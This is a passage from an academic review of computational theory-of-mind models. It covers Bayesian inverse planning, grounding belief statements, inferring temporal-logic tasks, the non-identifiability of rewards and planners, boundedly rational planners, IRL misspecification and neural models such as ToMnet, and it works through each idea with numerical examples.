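In BToM, the model of the food-truck experiments, a belief assigns a probability to every arrangement of trucks. But people usually attribute beliefs one statement at a time, and the statements can have logical structure, as in "she thinks there's a key in one of those boxes". *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) connects such statements to probabilistic beliefs. A language model translates each English statement into a formula built with "not", "and", "or", "there is" and "for all", inside a `believes` operator that names the believer.

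The observer first uses inverse planning to infer a joint distribution over the agent's goal and the state of the world. In this model the agent knows everything about the world, so its belief is the same as the true state. The probability of the statement $\psi$, that the agent believes $\phi$, is the total probability of the states in which $\phi$ is true:

$$P(\psi \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{actions})\,[\phi \text{ is true in } s]$$

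where the bracket is 1 if $\phi$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it isn't.

Ying and colleagues tested this with animations of a player who wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each door opens with a key of the same colour. Some of the keys are in closed boxes, and the player knows what each box contains but the participants don't. If the player needs a blue key and walks straight past box 1, there probably isn't a blue key in it. A hundred people each saw 9 of 18 scenarios. At several points they selected the gems the player was likely to want and rated two statements about the player's beliefs from 1 to 7. Some statements were complex, such as one that a blue or red key was in either box 2 or box 3.

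| Model | Correlation for goals | Correlation for belief statements |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, each statement starts at 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Full model, all states equally likely | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Player always moves closer to the gem, each statement starts at 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Observer ignores the player's actions | – | 0.19 |
| Observer knows what is in the boxes | – | 0.64 |

The third model fails because it can't explain why a player would walk away from a gem to fetch a key. Since the game consists largely of fetching keys, this model is a weak comparison. The last row is more informative. The truth about the boxes predicts people's ratings fairly well because the player's beliefs are always true, but it doesn't capture how the ratings change as evidence accumulates.

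The difference between 0.92 and 0.86 comes from the prior. Suppose each of two boxes is equally likely to be empty, hold a red key or hold a blue one. "Red in box 1" then has a prior probability of 0.33, and "red in box 1 or box 2" has 0.56 because it is true in more states. If the player's actions are twice as likely when a statement is true as when it is false, the first rises to 0.50 and the second to 0.71. Participants seemed to ignore this difference in priors and rate each statement by the evidence for it, as if it had started at 0.5. Both statements would then rise to 0.67.

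Ratings of this kind can't all be probabilities. Suppose the player walks straight to box 1, which has probability 0.9 if that box holds a red key and 0.1 otherwise. The evidence-based score is 0.90 for "red in box 1" but only 0.85 for "red in box 1 or box 2", because the second statement also covers states in which the red key is only in box 2, where the walk is unlikely. A probability couldn't fall in this way, since the second statement is true whenever the first is. Ying and colleagues accept that the scoring is "not Bayesian in the orthodox sense" but consider it reasonable, since people may be willing to say that someone believes something only when they have evidence for it. If so, the ratings partly measure what people think is worth saying, and the correlation of 0.92 does not purely measure how they infer beliefs.

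Because the model assumes that the player knows everything, it can't represent ignorance, doubt or false beliefs, such as thinking the café is open when it isn't. Ying and colleagues list uncertain, false and partial beliefs as future work. They also point out that people can think about a belief abstractly, without imagining a complete world in which it is true.

### More formulas than evidence

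Each new operator adds to the number of hypotheses. With three places, the operators "not", "eventually" and "always", and the connectives "and", "or" and "until", there are 54 formulas with three symbols, 2,187 with five and 111,537 with seven. The formula for the woman's desire has seven symbols. Many of these formulas are redundant or absurd, but an observer who searches by length still has to consider them.

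One way to shrink the space is to fix the form of the formula in advance. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, consider only tasks of the form

$$\varphi = \varphi_{\text{global}} \wedge \varphi_{\text{eventual}} \wedge \varphi_{\text{order}}$$

The three parts list what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and what must not happen until something else has. The woman's desire fits this template with four clauses: eventually the mailbox, eventually home, not the café until the mailbox, and not home until the mailbox. (This version is slightly stricter, because it doesn't let her call at home first.)

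Even so, many formulas fit after a few walks. The template allows 128 formulas for these three places, with no "always" clauses and the more flexible of Shah and colleagues' priors on order. If the observer sees the woman go to the mailbox, the café and then home, 48 of them fit. If she goes straight from the mailbox to home the next day, 16 still fit. More walks that satisfy her desire can't rule out any of these 16, because the 16 are her full desire and every version of it with one or more clauses missing.

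Shah and colleagues choose among them using what psychologists call the size principle, which gives a higher likelihood to the more restrictive of two hypotheses that fit the data. In their version, every clause doubles the likelihood of each walk that satisfies the formula. With equal priors, the full four-clause desire has a probability of 0.41 after the two walks and 0.94 after six.

This rule needs no knowledge of the map, but it counts clauses instead of the walks they exclude. "Not the café until the mailbox" already implies "eventually the mailbox", so adding the second clause rules out no walks but still doubles the likelihood. The café clause also raises the likelihood by the same factor whether the café is on her way or across town. The comparison with random actions avoids both problems, but the observer must calculate how often random actions satisfy each formula, which is hard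 in general.

Shah and colleagues tried their method on 71 recordings of people setting a dinner table. The large plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. With a prior that allowed only separate chains of steps, the model identified the correct rules. With the more flexible prior and all 71 recordings, it added a rule that the fork must go down before the spoon, which people had happened to do in all but four recordings. The recordings came from only six people, according to a longer version of the paper published in 2021, so the extra rule may reflect a few people's habits.

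The narrower prior did better here because the true rules had the form it allowed. The woman wants to visit the mailbox before both the café and home, but doesn't care which of those two comes first. A set of separate chains can't express that, so this prior would give her desire a probability of zero. A reviewer of the 2018 paper objected that its test tasks were too simple for its stated motivation, which was that people can often recognise a task done correctly before they can do it themselves.

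The template did save time. The method took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50, while a rival algorithm that searched through formulas in order of length took 33 minutes to consider three clauses and had not finished after 24 hours with five clauses. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues saved time by skipping some formulas. When every path that satisfies one formula also satisfies another, and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the narrower formula always scores at least as high, so the algorithm can skip the broader one. It had to calculate the random success rate for only 172 of the 930 candidates. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) later reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of an episode by storing the possible futures in a compressed form.

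When the evidence fits many formulas equally well, examples of failure help in a way that faster search doesn't. The 2021 version of Shah and colleagues' method also learns from demonstrations that an expert has rejected. If someone told the observer that "café, mailbox, home" was unacceptable to the woman, the observer could rule out the 8 of the 16 formulas that lack the café clause. A teacher can supply such examples, but someone watching a stranger in the street rarely gets them.

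The agent's efficiency can take their place. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) narrows the set of formulas by generating more efficient paths than the one the demonstrator took. A formula that allows such a path is a poor explanation, because a reasonably efficient agent should have taken it. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) combine a planner with guesses about which other paths the agent would accept or reject. Their algorithm chooses guesses that would make the observed behaviour more likely, then looks for tasks that agree with them. For the woman, it might guess that the shortcut through the café was unacceptable, since she would otherwise have used it. They report that the method identifies tasks written as finite automata from one or two expert demonstrations.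 Like every method that learns from detours, it assumes that the agent would have taken the shortcut if her task had allowed it.

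## Imperfect planners and explanations that behaviour cannot separate

An agent may ignore a shortcut because her task rules it out, because she does not know it exists, or because she has not thought far enough ahead to want it. Most inverse-planning models exclude the last explanation because they assume that the agent plans well and then sometimes takes a wrong step at random.

A mental state is identifiable if an observer could single it out from unlimited observations of behaviour. When two mental states predict the same behaviour in every situation the observer could see, more data cannot separate them. More often, they predict the same behaviour in one situation but not in another, and the observer needs to see the situation where the predictions differ.

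### Three reasons to leave without a coffee

Suppose the woman walks past a cash machine to a new café, reaches the counter and leaves without buying anything. The café takes only cash, and she has none. Perhaps she only wanted to look inside, which would be a slightly strange desire. Perhaps she thought the café took cards. Or perhaps she knew it took only cash but didn't plan beyond reaching the door.

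If each explanation gives this path a probability of 0.9, an observer who starts with equal odds still has equal odds after seeing it, and any number of similar first visits wouldn't change that. Her next visit might help the observer tell the explanations apart, because the staff have now told her about the cash.

| Explanation | First visit | Second visit | Cash machine beside the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
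| Only wanted to look inside | walks past the machine | walks past the machine | ignores it |
| Thought the café took cards | walks past the machine | stops at the machine | uses it |
| Planned no further than the door | walks past the machine | walks past the machine | uses it |

Suppose she does what the table predicts with probability 0.9 each time. If she stops at the machine on the second visit, the probability of the false belief rises from 0.33 to 0.82. If she walks past again, it falls to 0.05, and the other two explanations have a probability of 0.47 each. A change of layout can then separate those two. If the café installs a machine beside the counter and she uses it, the probability of the short-sighted plan rises to 0.82.

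This works only because the observer already knows how a woman who forgets and a woman with a false belief would each behave. Somebody who forgot about cash once may be more careful next time, and then the observer can no longer tell from a stop at the machine whether she had forgotten or had a false belief. The observer needs a theory of how she plans, and may not be able to infer one from her behaviour.

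### Any reward fits, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how they plan. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

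They then assume that the observer knows $\pi$ completely, so it knows what the person would do in every state. No further layout or revealed fact can add anything.

Every reward function $R$ is consistent with the policy $\pi$, because $R$ can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore reveals only the policy that the planner and reward produce together, not which planner or reward produced it.

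The natural remedy is Occam's razor, a prior that favours simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits also yields $\pi$ in one more step, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But a few extra instructions turn $\pi$ into any of three absurd pairs, which are therefore close to the minimum:

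| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Produces $\pi$ regardless of reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, otherwise 0 | She wants exactly what she does at every moment |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, otherwise 0 | She hates everything she does |

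Negating both parts of any planner-reward pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. The explanation that a woman loves coffee and plans well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that she hates coffee and always chooses the option she likes least.

The last premise is that the pair most people would call reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to record which choices are mistakes and how large they are, for example how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that $\pi$ doesn't determine either, since views about what is rational differ between cultures and vary within one person from one occasion to another.

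They offer this premise as a conjecture, and I think the argument depends on it more than it appears to. In their proofs, two pairs count as comparably simple if their lengths differ by less than some constant. But under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a ten-bit gap gives odds of 1,024 to one. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, Occam's razor could favour it quite strongly over the three absurd pairs. The negated pair would remain a close rival, because two minus signs add so little length.

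One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house that only four tens can beat, Bob has been playing as though he holds them, and she calls. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging it by his confidence. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would settle the question for most people, but only because they assume that she doesn't choose actions that work against her own aims.

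### What a structured prior takes for granted

Armstrong and Mindermann reach the same conclusion. People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

Structured priors supply some of the assumptions needed to separate explanations that fit the same behaviour. A grammar of desires has no short expression for "whatever the agent happens to do", because that desire would need a clause for every state. But the grammar doesn't constrain the planner, so a planner that ignores desires fits the behaviour equally well whether it is paired with a desire for coffee or a desire for tea.

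Inverse-planning models exclude such planners by fixing the choice rule in advance. For a single choice, the softmax rule gives the same probabilities if $\beta$ and every utility change sign together, so even requiring $\beta$ to be positive is a normative assumption. Without it, the observer cannot tell whether the agent likes or dislikes coffee.

Learning the prior from other people has the same problem. An observer can discover that most people in a town like coffee only by assuming a planner to interpret their choices. People who hated coffee but always chose the opposite of what they wanted would make the same choices. Structured priors therefore add information about desires but presuppose how desires lead to behaviour.

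A model can match observers' judgements even if these assumptions are wrong, but they must be correct for an observer to learn what the woman really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy a machine follows on her behalf, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits her behaviour.

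### An agent that plans a little way and starts again

Researchers can still choose assumptions that are closer to how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a few steps, carries them out and plans again.

Whenever its plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, the agent draws a random budget, the number of states it will consider before it stops thinking. It then searches forward from where it stands. Each candidate state $s$ has an estimated total cost

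$$f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting there and $h(s,g)$ is a rough guess at the remaining cost to the goal $g$. The agent picks the next state to consider with probability

$$P(s) \propto \exp\big(-f(s,g)/\gamma\big)$$

so a larger $\gamma$ (here the noise in the search) means more random exploration. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last state it picked, even if that state isn't the goal.

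Many of its mistakes come from $h$. In a game called Doors, Keys & Gems, each key opens one door and then disappears, and $h$ measures the distance to the gem while ignoring doors. Suppose a route through the first door looks 6 steps long, and fetching another key first looks like 10. With $\gamma = 1$, the search selects the route through the door with probability 0.98. An agent with a small budget then spends its only key before considering the second door, the same kind of mistake made by the woman who planned no further than the café door.

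Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) inverts this model with a particle filter in which each particle holds a possible goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, SIPS extends a particle's plan only if the plan doesn't already cover that step. After resampling, it also tries changing some particles, either by replacing the goal with one that looks close to the agent's position or by replanning from the point where the plan diverged from the observed path. Replacing goals allows a goal that the filter has dropped to return.

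Extending plans only when necessary reduces computation, whereas a standard softmax observer has to work out the best action from every state for every goal before it can interpret any behaviour.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. SIPS's inferences correlated with their average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax observer. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a key it needed for the blue gem. The softmax observer still rated the yellow gem more likely, because softmax noise makes an agent fairly likely to undo its own steps for no reason.

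Eight people is a very small sample, and the accuracy tests are more mixed. A quarter of the way along the path, SIPS ranked the true gem first in 74% of problems, compared with 44% for a softmax observer that had seen all the paths in advance. Three quarters of the way along, SIPS was still at 74% and the softmax observer had reached 80%. SIPS took 0.86 seconds per step on average and the softmax observer took 7.01. A softmax observer without the advance information never did better than chance. This was because its planning calculation failed to finish, so the result is weak evidence about its assumptions.

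The inefficient test paths also came from the same agent model that SIPS assumes. The fairer test used paths from five people, whose planning the researchers had not specified. Given the first three quarters of each path, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% in a game of stacking lettered blocks.

### Slips, misspellings and forgotten keys

People also press the wrong button, or get the goal slightly wrong. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the short-sighted planner. At each step the agent has a small chance of doing something it didn't plan. It also has a small chance of swapping its goal for a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and of later correcting itself.

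The length of a mistake helps to show its type. Suppose each step has a 0.05 probability of going in the wrong direction by accident, and a person has a 0.01 probability of leaving home without her keys. If she takes one step out of the house and turns round, a slip is the better explanation by 5 to 1. After two steps, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of forgotten keys, and if she turns round at the bus stop, a slip is no longer a plausible explanation.

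Alanqary and colleagues tested the model on 16 paths in the gem game and 16 in the block game, with 18 and 27 participants after exclusions. The model's goal inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 and 0.86. On one path, the agent used up a key on the first door to the red gem and could never open the next. As soon as it opened the first door, people concluded that it wanted the red gem. The softmax model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without keys. When the agent had stacked "paer", people inferred "pear", while the softmax model rated "reap" more likely because it was fewer moves away.

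The full model didn't always do best. On gem-game paths where the only errors were slips, models that allowed only slips did slightly better. In the block game, other models did slightly better on slips and on bad plans. The softmax model did surprisingly well on the bad plans, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which are easy to treat as noise. The researchers chose the parameters that gave the highest correlations with the same judgements, but the full model kept its advantage under most other settings.

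The researchers conclude that people intuitively tell the different kinds of mistake apart. Goal ratings can't establish this, since someone can get the goal right without knowing what went wrong. When asked about the last two paths they had seen, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem game and 70% in the block game, but they identified slips correctly only 20% of the time.

Later models have kept some form of the softmax rule. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) combines it with limited search, so the agent chooses noisily among actions whose values it has only partly worked out. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) combines it with optimal planning and acknowledges that this covers only unsystematic deviations.

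### Temptation and ignorance

Some systematic deviations concern time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models an agent that may have false beliefs and may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward $d$ steps away counts for $\frac{1}{1+kd}$ of its full value. Such an agent can change its mind as rewards come closer.

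Suppose $k = 1$, a donut is worth 5, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, and walking carries no penalty. The donut shop is five steps from home, and the café is three steps further along the same street. At home, the discounted values are $5/6 \approx 0.83$ for the donut and $10/9 \approx 1.11$ for the meal, so the agent sets out for the café. Outside the donut shop, they are 5 and $10/4 = 2.5$, so the agent goes in.

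A "naive" agent doesn't anticipate this, because it expects to keep weighing the options as it does at home. A "sophisticated" agent anticipates the change. If a back street avoids the donut shop but adds two steps, the meal at the end of it counts for $10/11 = 0.91$, which is still more than 0.83, so the sophisticated agent takes the back street. Someone who assumed optimal planning would infer that the naive agent loves donuts and the sophisticated agent likes back streets.

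Evans and colleagues infer utilities, beliefs, the discount rate, the noise and the type of agent together, and more than one explanation can fit the same behaviour. An agent that passes one branch of a donut chain and eats at another may have given in to temptation, may prefer that branch, or may not have known that the nearer one was open. An agent that takes the long way to the café may be avoiding donuts, or may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing the shop was closed.

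People's explanations depended on what they knew about the agent. In one experiment, 120 participants learned that the agent knew all about the restaurants and saw it choose the vegetarian café twice beforehand. They rated explanations about temptation highest. In another, 71 participants without this background wrote their own explanations, and they cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation produces these paths only for a narrow range of utilities. For example, the naive agent would have walked on if the meal were worth much more than the donut.

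In a third experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat donuts twice and take the long route to the vegetarian café once. 54% thought that the agent preferred the café (interval 47% to 61%), close to the model's probability of 0.59. The interval includes 50%, so this isn't evidence of a majority. But a model without temptation infers a preference for donuts, and people clearly didn't base their judgments only on the number of meals.

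### Learning how one person thinks

A budget, a discount rate and a chance of error are parameters of a planner that otherwise works the same way in everyone. Jara-Ettinger objects that people with the same beliefs and desires may think differently, so an observer has to learn how each person thinks. For example, one poker player calculates odds while another reads faces, and changing $\beta$ can't account for that difference.

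The simplest response is to give each person's way of planning its own prior and update it, as hierarchical models do for tastes. Suppose the observer knows that two neighbours both want coffee and both know that the café takes only cash. In four visits, one has forgotten her cash three times and the other never has. With a uniform prior on the rate of forgetting, the chance of forgetting next time is $4/6 = 0.67$ for the first neighbour and $1/6 = 0.17$ for the second. On the fifth visit both leave without a coffee. If the only other explanation is a change of mind, with a probability of 0.1, the observer should be 87% sure that the first neighbour forgot her cash and 63% sure that the second did.

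This calculation needs four earlier visits on which the observer knew what the neighbours wanted. Without them, the observer again cannot separate each person's planner from their reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Rohin Shah and colleagues met significant practical challenges when they tried to learn a behavioural model and a reward function in two separate steps.

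Jara-Ettinger also suggests, much as Baker and colleagues do, that observers rely on a simplified model of other people. If so, making the planner more detailed could give a better description of how people act but a worse one of how observers interpret those actions.

The way a person acts may also change while the observer watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the reward function of an agent that is still learning to pursue it. They consider agents whose behaviour settles into a softmax policy, and "no-regret" agents, whose average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. For each kind, they prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

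### When the assumed planner is nearly right

No model of human planning will be exactly correct, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate studied this question mathematically in that paper and in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

Let $f$ be the planner that the observer assumes and $g$ the one the agent really has. The central condition for $f$ to be robust is that, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

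$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1,R_2) \le \epsilon$$

In words, if the observer explains the behaviour with $R_1$ when the true reward function is $R_2$, the two must be close. Skalse and Abate use a distance $d$ that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Comparing reward values directly wouldn't work, since doubling every reward changes the values but not what the agent prefers.

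If the softmax model is correct, the observer recovers a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect this ranking in the original environment, but it may in a new one. Even a slight mistake about the discount factor or the effects of the agent's actions can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

A small mistake about the discount factor can lead to a large error. The woman only wants coffee, which is worth 5 to her, and her discount factor is 0.90, but the observer thinks it is 0.91. Another reward function adds the paving stone from the earlier example, giving her 910 for stepping on to it and taking away 1,000 when she steps off. With a discount factor of 0.91, the loss one step later counts for 910 and cancels the gain, so the observer's model predicts the same behaviour with or without the stone's rewards.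 With her real discount factor, the loss counts for only 900, so each visit to the stone would be worth 10, twice as much as the coffee. Someone who used this reward function to plan her day would then have her stepping on and off the stone. Multiplying the stone's rewards by ten makes the error ten times as large.

The usual models are probably also wrong about discounting, since people who discount hyperbolically have no single discount factor. Still, these theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, so the large errors they allow may not be typical. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models did lead to large errors, but better models reduced them.

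The theorems also allow the observer to rule out some reward functions beforehand, and a structured prior can help with this. A prior that allows rewards only for things people plausibly want, such as coffee or company, excludes the paving stone. However, it would also prevent the observer from inferring the correct reward for a woman who really did like the stone.

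## Hand-built, learned and automatically written models of the agent

A model can infer that the woman likes the paving stone only if that desire is on its list of things she might want. In most of the models so far, researchers wrote that list by hand, and also chose the variables, the arrows between them and the rule that turns beliefs and desires into actions. A neural network can instead learn much of this from recorded behaviour, and a language model can write it from a description of the situation.

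| Model of the agent | Data needed | New situations | Can an observer change a belief and recompute the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Very little | A new map is easy, but new rules need a modeller | Yes |
| Learned | Thousands of recorded paths | Works best for agents and places like those in training | Only if the predicted action depends on a separate belief variable |
| Automatically written | None for the task itself, but a language model trained on a great deal of text | A new description produces a new model | Yes, if the written model includes the belief |

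Suppose coffee is worth 10 to the woman and the café is five steps west, while tea is worth 6 and the tea shop is three steps east. Each step costs 1, so the trips have utilities of 5 and 3, and with $\beta = 1$ she goes west with probability 0.88. If she thought the café had closed, the trip west would have a utility of −5, and the probability would fall to 0.0003. A hand-built model gives this answer once the belief in it is changed. A system that has learned only that she usually walks west doesn't represent her beliefs, so it can't help an observer decide whether to tell her the café is closed.

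### What a hand-built model costs

Baker and colleagues' food-truck model works on a new campus once someone draws the map. But the researchers had to supply the possible arrangements of trucks, the values a truck could have, the penalty for each step and a rule for what the student sees from each spot. If the trucks started closing at two o'clock, a modeller would have to add the time of day and the student's beliefs about it. A language such as memo shortens the code, but the modeller still decides what to include in the model.

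Computation grows with the number of hypotheses. A fourth food truck would raise the number of possible desires from 343 to 2,401. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues point out in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) that an observer who treats a person as a noisy optimiser may have to solve a separate decision problem for every candidate goal. In their task, a person and a robot stack nine pieces in a grid of 64 cells without knowing each other's goals, and exact planning for both is impractical.

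### A network that learns from many agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of agents it had not seen before. One part of the network takes an agent's past episodes and summarises them as a list of numbers, the agent's "character". Another part takes the current episode so far and produces a second list, the agent's "mental state". A third part uses both lists to predict the agent's next action and which objects it will take. Training on many agents gives the network something like a prior over agents in general, and the two lists work like a posterior for the current agent.

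In the first experiment, the agents acted at random on grids of 11 by 11 squares. Each had fixed probabilities for five actions (four directions and staying put), which the researchers drew from a Dirichlet distribution with the same parameter $\alpha$ for every action. After seeing an agent take an action once, an ideal observer who knows $\alpha$ expects the same action next time with probability

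$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{5\alpha + 1}$$

This is 0.96 at $\alpha = 0.01$, where most agents nearly always repeat a single action, and 0.25 at $\alpha = 3$. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 agents of each kind, and its predictions came close to the ideal ones although they had not given it the formula. When they trained one network on several kinds of agent together, it also learned to infer each agent's kind, as an observer with a hierarchical prior would.

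How well the learned prior predicts a new agent depends on how closely that agent resembles the training agents. After an erratic agent steps left once, a network trained on the most predictable agents would assign probability 0.96 to another step left, when the correct probability is 0.25.

Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet also learned to infer the goals of agents that plan, and that its predictions accounted for agents' false beliefs. They could also train it to output those beliefs explicitly. However, the network predicts beliefs and actions in parallel, so changing a predicted belief would not change the predicted action. The network's internal vectors do affect the predicted action, but none of them is labelled as a specific belief, such as "thinks the café is closed".

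### Separate outputs for beliefs and desires

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) designed a network whose predicted goal depends on explicit beliefs and desires. They tested it on simulated pedestrians who move between 24 locations, four in each of six categories: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home.

A pedestrian's desires are fixed preferences over the 24 locations. Its beliefs are 24 yes-or-no entries, one for whether each location is open. All the locations are open, so a pedestrian's only possible false beliefs are that some are closed. For each trip, the simulator draws a category, then a location in it that the pedestrian believes to be open, then a nearly shortest route.

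Suppose a pedestrian wants food on half its trips and chooses among the four food places with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If it thinks its favourite has closed, the simulator removes that place and rescales the other three probabilities to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The favourite's share of all trips falls from 0.30 to 0, and the second choice's rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

The network reads ten earlier trips by the same pedestrian, five recent trips and the current path so far. It summarises these as $z_d$, $z_r$ and $z_\tau$, then computes

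$$\hat\pi = \text{softmax}(W_d z_d + c_d), \qquad \hat b = \sigma\big(W_b[z_d, z_r] + c_b\big), \qquad P(g) = f(\hat\pi, \hat b, z_\tau)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ and $\hat b$ are the estimates of the pedestrian's desires and beliefs, with one number for each location. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the network learns $W$, $c$ and $f$. The estimate of beliefs uses both older and recent trips because someone who used to visit a café often and has stopped may think it has closed. Past trips can influence the predicted goal $g$ only through $\hat\pi$ and $\hat b$, which makes these two a bottleneck.

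The simulator labelled each of the 2,040 training trips with the pedestrian's true desires, beliefs and goal, so the experiment can't show that a network would discover beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. Records of real people's movements have no such labels. Somebody also had to build a model of the agent by hand to write the simulator, although the network needs only paths once it is trained.

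Doering and colleagues compared how often each model ranked the true goal first. In the results below, the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training.

| Model | Familiar pedestrians, half the path | Familiar pedestrians, whole path | New pedestrians, half the path | New pedestrians, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 13.3% | 13.3% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
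| Hand-built Bayesian model | 34.0% | 94.4% | 39.8% | 94.2% |
| Network, current path only | 25.8% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Network with past trips, no mental-state labels | 26.3% | 41.3% | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| Network with past trips and labels, no bottleneck | 28.5% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| Network with the bottleneck | 34.4% | 51.9% | 38.0% | 55.9% |

The hand-built model takes its prior from past visits and assumes that pedestrians head fairly directly for their goals, which is nearly how the simulator generates routes. Halfway along the path, the network with the bottleneck was about as accurate as the hand-built model. At the end it was much less accurate, partly because it averages over the whole path and so gives little weight to where the pedestrian has arrived.

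The bottleneck's lead in the table over the network with the same labels is uncertain. In a separate check with five training runs of each, the network without the bottleneck was more accurate (25.3% against 19.6%). The two were about equal when false beliefs were more common. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the bottleneck keeps accuracy competitive while allowing someone to edit a belief or desire.

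The network infers beliefs poorly. It gets 76% of the belief entries right, but a model that labelled everything open would get 86%, because pedestrians believe only 13.5% of locations to be closed. Training weighted closed entries five times as heavily as open ones, which encourages the network to label open entries as closed. F1 is a more useful measure, which balances the share of closed entries that a model finds against the share of its "closed" labels that are right. The network's F1 was 0.39, and it rose to 0.52 when the simulator produced more false beliefs. Doering and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the scarcity of closed entries was largely to blame for the low score. However, the network's lead over a model that labelled everything closed shrank, because that model would have scored 0.24 in the first setting and 0.46 in the second.

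### Changing a desire and changing a belief

The bottleneck lets researchers change a mental state and recompute the goal. To test whether the recomputed goal makes sense, Doering and colleagues stopped each path halfway and replaced the estimated desires with a desire for a single other category. The probability of going somewhere in that category rose by 0.34 on average for familiar pedestrians, and by about the same for new ones.

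Changing beliefs had much less effect. When the researchers marked the true goal as closed and the other locations in its category as open, the goal's probability fell by only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. A simulated pedestrian never heads for a place it thinks is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. For familiar pedestrians, the evidence for any fall was borderline (p = 0.052) when the researchers counted each pedestrian once instead of counting each trip.

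One likely reason is that the current path, $z_\tau$, bypasses the bottleneck and still points towards the old goal. Training also does little to make the network use its estimate of beliefs. When the researchers removed that estimate and retrained the network, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, whereas removing the estimate of desires reduced accuracy substantially.

In a stricter test, the simulator changed the pedestrian's own belief or desire halfway along the path and let it choose a goal again. The network's first choice matched the pedestrian's in 6% to 22% of cases across conditions, and its top five included the pedestrian's choice in 33% to 47%. Picking locations at random would give about 4% and 21%, respectively.

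To use the method on real people, Doering and colleagues would replace the labels with indirect evidence. Frequent visits can serve as evidence of desires. Beliefs are harder to infer, but if travellers change their routes only after an operator announces a closure, the timing suggests what they believed before and after the announcement. The network also has one belief output for each of the 24 locations, so adding a 25th would require a different design.

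### Letting a language model propose the variables

A language model can suggest goals and beliefs that no modeller listed in advance. Davidson and colleagues had a language model draft goal programs for people to correct. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process for questions about stories, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model.

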